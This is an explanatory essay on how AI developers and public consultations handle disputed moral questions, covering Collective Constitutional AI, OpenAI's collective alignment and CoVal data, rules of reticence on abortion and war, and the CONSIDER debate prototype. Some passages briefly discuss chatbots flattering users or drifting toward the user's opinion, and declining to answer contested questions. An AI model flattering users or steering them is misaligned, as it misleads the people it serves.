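A consultation in Yemen in early 2025 is the clearest example of the limits of agreement. Political parties had already drafted a vision of the country as a federal democracy by 2040, and CMI wanted to know what young people thought of it. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) reports that a WhatsApp chatbot asked ten open questions of 150 politically active young people whom the parties had nominated. About 60% of the answers were voice messages. Software then grouped the arguments and linked each one to the participant's own words. Participants answered the chatbot separately, so they did not deliberate with one another.

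Of the participants, 77% viewed the vision favourably, many on condition that someone could show how to carry it out. Only 8.7% were mainly negative, and their objections mostly concerned whether Yemen should remain one country or the south should become independent. On three other questions the group split almost evenly:

- whether national reconciliation is possible before a political settlement
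- whether foreign involvement helps recovery or prolongs the conflict
- whether democratic institutions or stability should come first

CMI shared the full results, including the three splits, with the participants and the parties, who could then see what they still had to debate. A mediator who saw only the 77% might have concluded that young Yemenis were ready to carry out the plan.

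## How AI developers handle moral questions that stay in dispute

The organisers of the consultation in Yemen could report that participants split evenly on three questions and leave the political parties to debate them. AI developers have less freedom, because a chatbot asked about abortion has to respond somehow, even if only by declining to answer. Developers who ask the public for rules therefore have to decide what to do when people disagree. In the two best-documented cases, they kept the rules with broad support and dropped most of the rest, which left the disputed questions to the company and its models.

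### What the public constitution left out

Anthropic trains its models partly with *Constitutional AI*, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from these choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public to write such a list.

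*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements on Pol.is and cast 38,252 votes. The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but participants had to have some familiarity with generative AI. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything a constitution could not control, which left 275 statements.

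The software sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A statement that 95% of the first group and 20% of the second support scores 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, even though it would have majority support overall if the groups were the same size. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed support from about 85% of each group, or higher support in one to make up for lower support in the other.

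The researchers chose this cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not because of any view about how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they feared that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, then merged similar ones into 75 principles. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cutoff, and a longer constitution would have included more divisive ones.

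Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and a demand not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others divided the two groups. The published examples are one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements the researchers supplied to start the process.

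They had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including those on protecting free speech, supporting democracy and putting marginalised communities first. Of the eight, only the one against conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles. The final list doesn't mention abortion or war, and it mentions religion only in a principle about accepting all types of people.

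Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes. The median statement would score 75 out of 100 on the agreement index used for the Habermas Machine. But people had voted mostly on general statements about a chatbot's manners, honesty and helpfulness.

The dispute over abortion returns when someone applies the principles. Under one of them, the grader model should prefer the reply least likely to "cause harm to the user or anyone else". If a pregnant woman asks for the nearest abortion clinic, the two sides disagree about whether "anyone else" includes the fetus. The public did not vote on that question, so the grader model's earlier training determines the answer, and the people who endorsed the principle don't see this happen.

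Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and more often declined to give political opinions. Its answers to opinion polls were also 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, probably because of these refusals. The differences might have been larger with better training data. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, concedes that training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

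More recent methods draw on people's reasons as well as their votes. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way to generate a constitution from what users say they value in AI and why they prefer one reply to another. Participants found the result more pluralistic than a constitution inferred from preferences alone. However, even with a better record of people's reasons, a developer still has to decide what to do when two good reasons lead to opposite replies.

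### Where OpenAI's participants disagreed

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed prompts on which people might reasonably differ. Each person saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

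People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was already trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec.

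An average can hide sharp disputes, as in the survey of reflection mechanisms. The figure would also be 80% if 90% of people agreed with the model on three-quarters of the comparisons and only half did on the rest.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were common across the sample and left disagreement among participants for future research. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. It did not adopt two changes that had substantial support among participants. It rejected tailoring political content more closely to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

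OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, because participants had judged single replies and had no occasion to consider how millions of them could affect an election. Still, the refusal shows that the public's role was advisory and that OpenAI kept the final decision. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the changes it drew from their answers matched what they had meant.

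### Conflicting criteria for a good reply

In a follow-up, OpenAI published the disagreements themselves. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts. The same participants rated criteria that the researchers supplied and wrote some of their own. The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a shorter "core" version, language models and human reviewers chose up to four criteria per prompt that were highly rated and compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

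One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full list, the chatbot should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. Under another it should explain the Islamic context, and under a third it should point out patriarchal power. The core list requires a neutral tone, without praise or condemnation, and a mention of the effects on gender equality, but has no criterion about Islam. A Senegalese imam might see this as a secular agenda, and a women's rights campaigner might think the neutral tone evades the issue.

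Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Two of the four core criteria were that the chatbot should stay neutral without expressing personal opinions, and that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The selection process had treated these as compatible. But to a parent who believes that gay relationships are sinful, a chatbot that meets the second criterion has taken a side and so fails the first.

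Two GPT-5 models received credit for meeting both criteria, but one of them had offered the parent a choice of scripts, including one that said "our faith teaches that sex is for marriage between a man and a woman". It is hard to see how a reply that helps a parent teach this also affirms the moral equality of gay relationships. A model may therefore score high because the scoring overlooked a conflict rather than because the model resolved it.

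*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) reproduces other requests from the dataset that are just as hard to answer neutrally and that caused strong disagreement. One user wanted bullet points praising arranged marriage, without Western criticism, for a talk at a mosque. Another, a creationist, wanted to demand that a teacher stop teaching evolution.

Disagreement about replies is common even without such prompts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that people who rated the same reply on a five-point scale gave it different ratings in 85.3% of cases. That figure counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement, so it measures how often people differ but not by how much. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the views in their data as irreconcilable. They write that when people are split, any single score represents a particular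 compromise, and a low score need not mean that the model has failed.

### Rules for abortion, religion and war

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has written a position on abortion for its models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and by default keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. If asked whether abortion is wrong, Claude would set out the main arguments without choosing between them.

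The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included sections on assuming an objective point of view and on presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. A user who asks for the best case against abortion and then for the best case in favour should therefore get both. The same rules cover whether God exists and whether a country was right to go to war.

The main reason for reticence, as in the moral graph experiment, is that a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has no mandate to steer them on a question that divides them. Many users also seem to want restraint. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Without being asked about bias or influence, 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions. Some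 wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

But people who ask for neutrality can want different things. Participants who named a source of bias complained of Western, Eurocentric or "woke" viewpoints. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some people took truthfulness to mean citing reliable sources or expert consensus, some took it to mean presenting all sides, and some took it to mean telling them unpopular things. On abortion, one user might want the position of the main medical associations, while another might believe those associations have taken a side.

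Participants also disagreed about safety restrictions. About 11% mentioned them, and of those, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. The answers came from English-speaking online workers and averaged only 40 words, so they show what was on people's minds rather than their considered views. They still suggest that people who agree on a word such as "truthful" would soon disagree once they discussed particular replies.

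The main objection to reticence is that a chatbot cannot describe a moral dispute without making choices that one side may reject. It has to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child". If it says that abortion is safer for the woman than childbirth, it leaves out a death that an opponent of abortion would count. When describing a war, it has to call an area "occupied" or "disputed". The organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue took care to avoid that choice in their own account. A refusal also has effects, since declining to help a woman find a clinic makes an abortion slightly harder to get and helping her makes it slightly easier.

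Developers also have to decide which questions count as contested. Most would want a chatbot to state plainly that species evolved, which a creationist parent would consider one-sided. If the chatbot presented evolution and creation as two reasonable views, a biologist would call that misleading. The usual approach is to stay neutral on values and state facts plainly, but this works poorly when people disagree about whether a question is one of fact or value. For example, whether an embryo is a human being can look like a question of biology to one person and a moral question to another.

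OpenAI has tried to measure political bias in its models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news analysis, objects that the company never defined bias. OpenAI's tests checked for behaviours such as expressing political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of an issue. A model could use one side's vocabulary throughout and still pass them all.

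In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood raises the related worry that a constitution may carry the cultural outlook of its writers. Even the idea that a good adviser keeps quiet about right and wrong is more accepted in some traditions than in others. Many religious believers expect moral guidance from anyone they ask for advice.

These objections show that reticence benefits some people and disadvantages others, but not that a chatbot should start taking sides. Companies should defend reticence as the least bad way to serve people who disagree. A developer could make it fairer by having committed people on both sides check the wording of common answers, as Israeli and Palestinian representatives checked the joint statements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and names public input as one way to change it. This gives people who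 dislike a rule some hope of reversing it, although the company still chooses which changes to make.

### How models judge when people disagree

Requiring a language model to give a verdict may reveal leanings that a balanced answer would hide. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* with 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One dilemma was whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts, partly so that the tested models would not recognise them, and compared 51,776 human judgments with those of ten models.

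They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, and calculated the gap:

gap = |share of people who found the action acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that did|

Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, and the gap grew as people became more divided. Across all the dilemmas, the gap averaged 0.25 for OpenAI's models, the best single models, and 0.22 for a panel that combined several models. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the panel.

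This pattern is partly arithmetic. A model that always sides with the majority has a gap of only 0.05 when 95% of people agree, but 0.5 when people are evenly split, so any model that answers consistently will look worse on divisive questions. The study does show that models often give one verdict where people would give two, so a user who asks only a chatbot may never learn that the question is controversial.

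Closing the gap would not necessarily help that user. If half of the public approves of an action, a model that gives an approving answer in half of its conversations matches the public perfectly, but the verdict each user gets is random. A single answer that explained both views would be more useful, but the test did not allow one.

In the models' explanations, ten values accounted for 81.6% of all mentions, whereas people's ten most common values accounted for 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy was the most common value for both, but it made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. If models reason about abortion in the same way, they will tend to emphasise the value that supporters of legal abortion often put first, even when trying to be balanced. The study cannot confirm this, because it covered everyday conflicts among Reddit users, not abortion or war. Its models are also well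 behind the best ones now available.

Russo and colleagues reduced the mismatch between models' judgments and human ones by prompting models with values that people tend to raise on a given topic. This improved alignment by 64.3% and made the models' explanations more varied. A developer could use a similar method to check that an answer about abortion includes the considerations each side finds most important.

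### A slate of opinions

Developers can also represent several opinions instead of looking for one text that everyone accepts. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, proposes using a language model to write a *slate*, a short list of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. This resembles proportional representation in a parliament, where a party with a fifth of the votes gets about a fifth of the seats.

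Suppose 100 people write down their views on abortion and the slate has five places. Each statement then represents 100/5 = 20 people. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. The language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 people would support most strongly.
2. That statement goes on the slate, and those 20 people now have a representative.
3. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80 people.
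4. The process ends when everyone has a statement.

The aim is that if any 20 people would all rate some statement highly, at least one of them should already have a statement they rate as highly. In this example, 20 people who want a total ban would get a statement calling for one. Under group-aware consensus, that statement would have failed, and the list might have contained only a call for better support for pregnant women. Ten people with an unusual view have no such guarantee, because they are too few to fill a place on the list.

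Fish and colleagues tried the method on opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt that the slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. Few people have moral convictions about that topic, but the method should suit abortion better than most procedures do, because nobody has to endorse an opponent's statement and it therefore requires less than meta-consensus.

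A chatbot could use a slate to describe what people think, and researchers have begun to test how well models do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists OvertonBench, a benchmark that uses a representative American sample to measure whether answers to political and social questions cover the range of people's views. But to decide whether the chatbot should help a woman find a clinic, someone still has to choose among the slate's five statements or find a rule that does not depend on them.

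Developers could give different groups different models. *PLURAL* (2026) tested an adapted model with people in India, Brazil and Japan, who preferred its replies to an unadapted model's about two-thirds of the time. The preference was clear in India and Japan but not statistically significant in Brazil. Separate models may work for manners and customs, but they are less promising for abortion, which divides people within each country. Someone who believes abortion is wrong everywhere would also not be satisfied if their own chatbot agreed with them but a neighbour's recommended an abortion clinic.

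### Radical moral disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disputes may lack the common ground that argument requires. When two people argue, they normally share many beliefs and ways of checking claims, so each can appeal to something the other already accepts. If they disagree about whether a bridge is safe, they can agree to let an engineer test it. In a deep disagreement, they differ on what Fogelin called *framework propositions*, the basic assumptions that determine what counts as a reason. A reason that relies on one framework then does not count as a reason in the other.

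Suppose Maria believes that a fetus has a soul from conception, and Tom believes that only a being with some awareness can have rights. Tom cites evidence that an early fetus feels nothing. Maria accepts the evidence but replies that feeling has nothing to do with having a soul. She cites scripture, which Tom does not regard as evidence. Neither has made a mistake in logic, and more facts will not settle their disagreement.

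Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, draw on this argument and on an earlier account of *radical moral disagreement*, which has seven characteristics:

- the views collide, especially where a group needs one policy
- the dispute persists even in good conditions for dialogue
- it provokes strong emotions and touches people's identities
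- positions move towards opposite extremes
- people try to silence or stigmatise the other side
- the conflict disrupts communities and institutions
- the parties disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues conclude that expecting convergence in such disputes is unrealistic and often inappropriate. This is partly true by definition, because a dispute that good dialogue resolved would not count as radical. The definition therefore cannot show in advance that abortion or a particular war belongs in the category. They also say that the same conflict of values can go well or badly depending on how people discuss it.

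Fogelin's argument likewise applies to some pairs of opponents more than others. Maria and Tom disagree about what gives a being rights, but many people who disagree about abortion law agree on that and differ over rape, late diagnoses or what a ban would achieve. The argument is also about reasons, and people can change their basic assumptions through experience, as the woman in the moral graph experiment did when her faith matured, even if no argument could have compelled them to.

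### CONSIDER

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER for people on either side of a radical moral disagreement. They criticise chatbots that try to move users towards the midpoint of an opinion scale. Someone whose rating moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to a confident chatbot. CONSIDER aims instead at *value clarification*, helping users understand what they believe, why, and exactly where an opponent would disagree.

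The rationale comes from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons in *On Liberty* to listen to opposing views. The other view may be right. If it is wrong, it may still contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, answering it keeps one's own belief from becoming "dead dogma", which a person repeats without understanding. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

The tool has five stages:

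1. The user picks a topic such as abortion, immigration or war and narrows it to something concrete, for example whether a particular action in a particular war was justified.
2. A chatbot asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
3. A separate AI agent writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, non-negotiable commitments and a main reason for rejecting the user's position.
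4. Another agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.
5. Further models analyse the conversation and show the user where the two positions agreed, where they differed and which values mattered most.

The third stage guards against flattery by giving the opponent a fixed profile, with its own position to defend. If one chatbot made up the opposing view as it went along, it might drift towards the user's opinion or simply reverse the user's phrases.

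The fifth stage also rates users' "epistemic humility", including how far they admitted uncertainty. A person with a strong moral conviction may be certain and still have listened carefully, so the rating could seem to penalize faith. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues accept that the tool is based on a liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate, and that it could be counterproductive elsewhere.

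They also warn that users may come to prefer an AI opponent to a human one because it is less trouble, adopt the chatbot's summary of their values as their own, or treat the exchange as a contest. The AI might also present a narrow range of opposing views. The most serious risk for this kind of dispute is what they call the "entrenchment paradox", in which an attack on a belief close to someone's identity leaves them more attached to it. Baron and Leshner's experiments give some further reason for concern, because people accepted fewer exceptions to their protected values after stating them, and CONSIDER asks users to state their values before the opponent speaks.

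CONSIDER is still at the design stage. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report no trial with ordinary users and call for controlled experiments. A good trial would measure users' moral conviction beforehand, then ask them to describe the opposing position and have people who hold it judge whether the description is fair. It would also need to check whether users were more willing to talk to a human opponent some weeks later.
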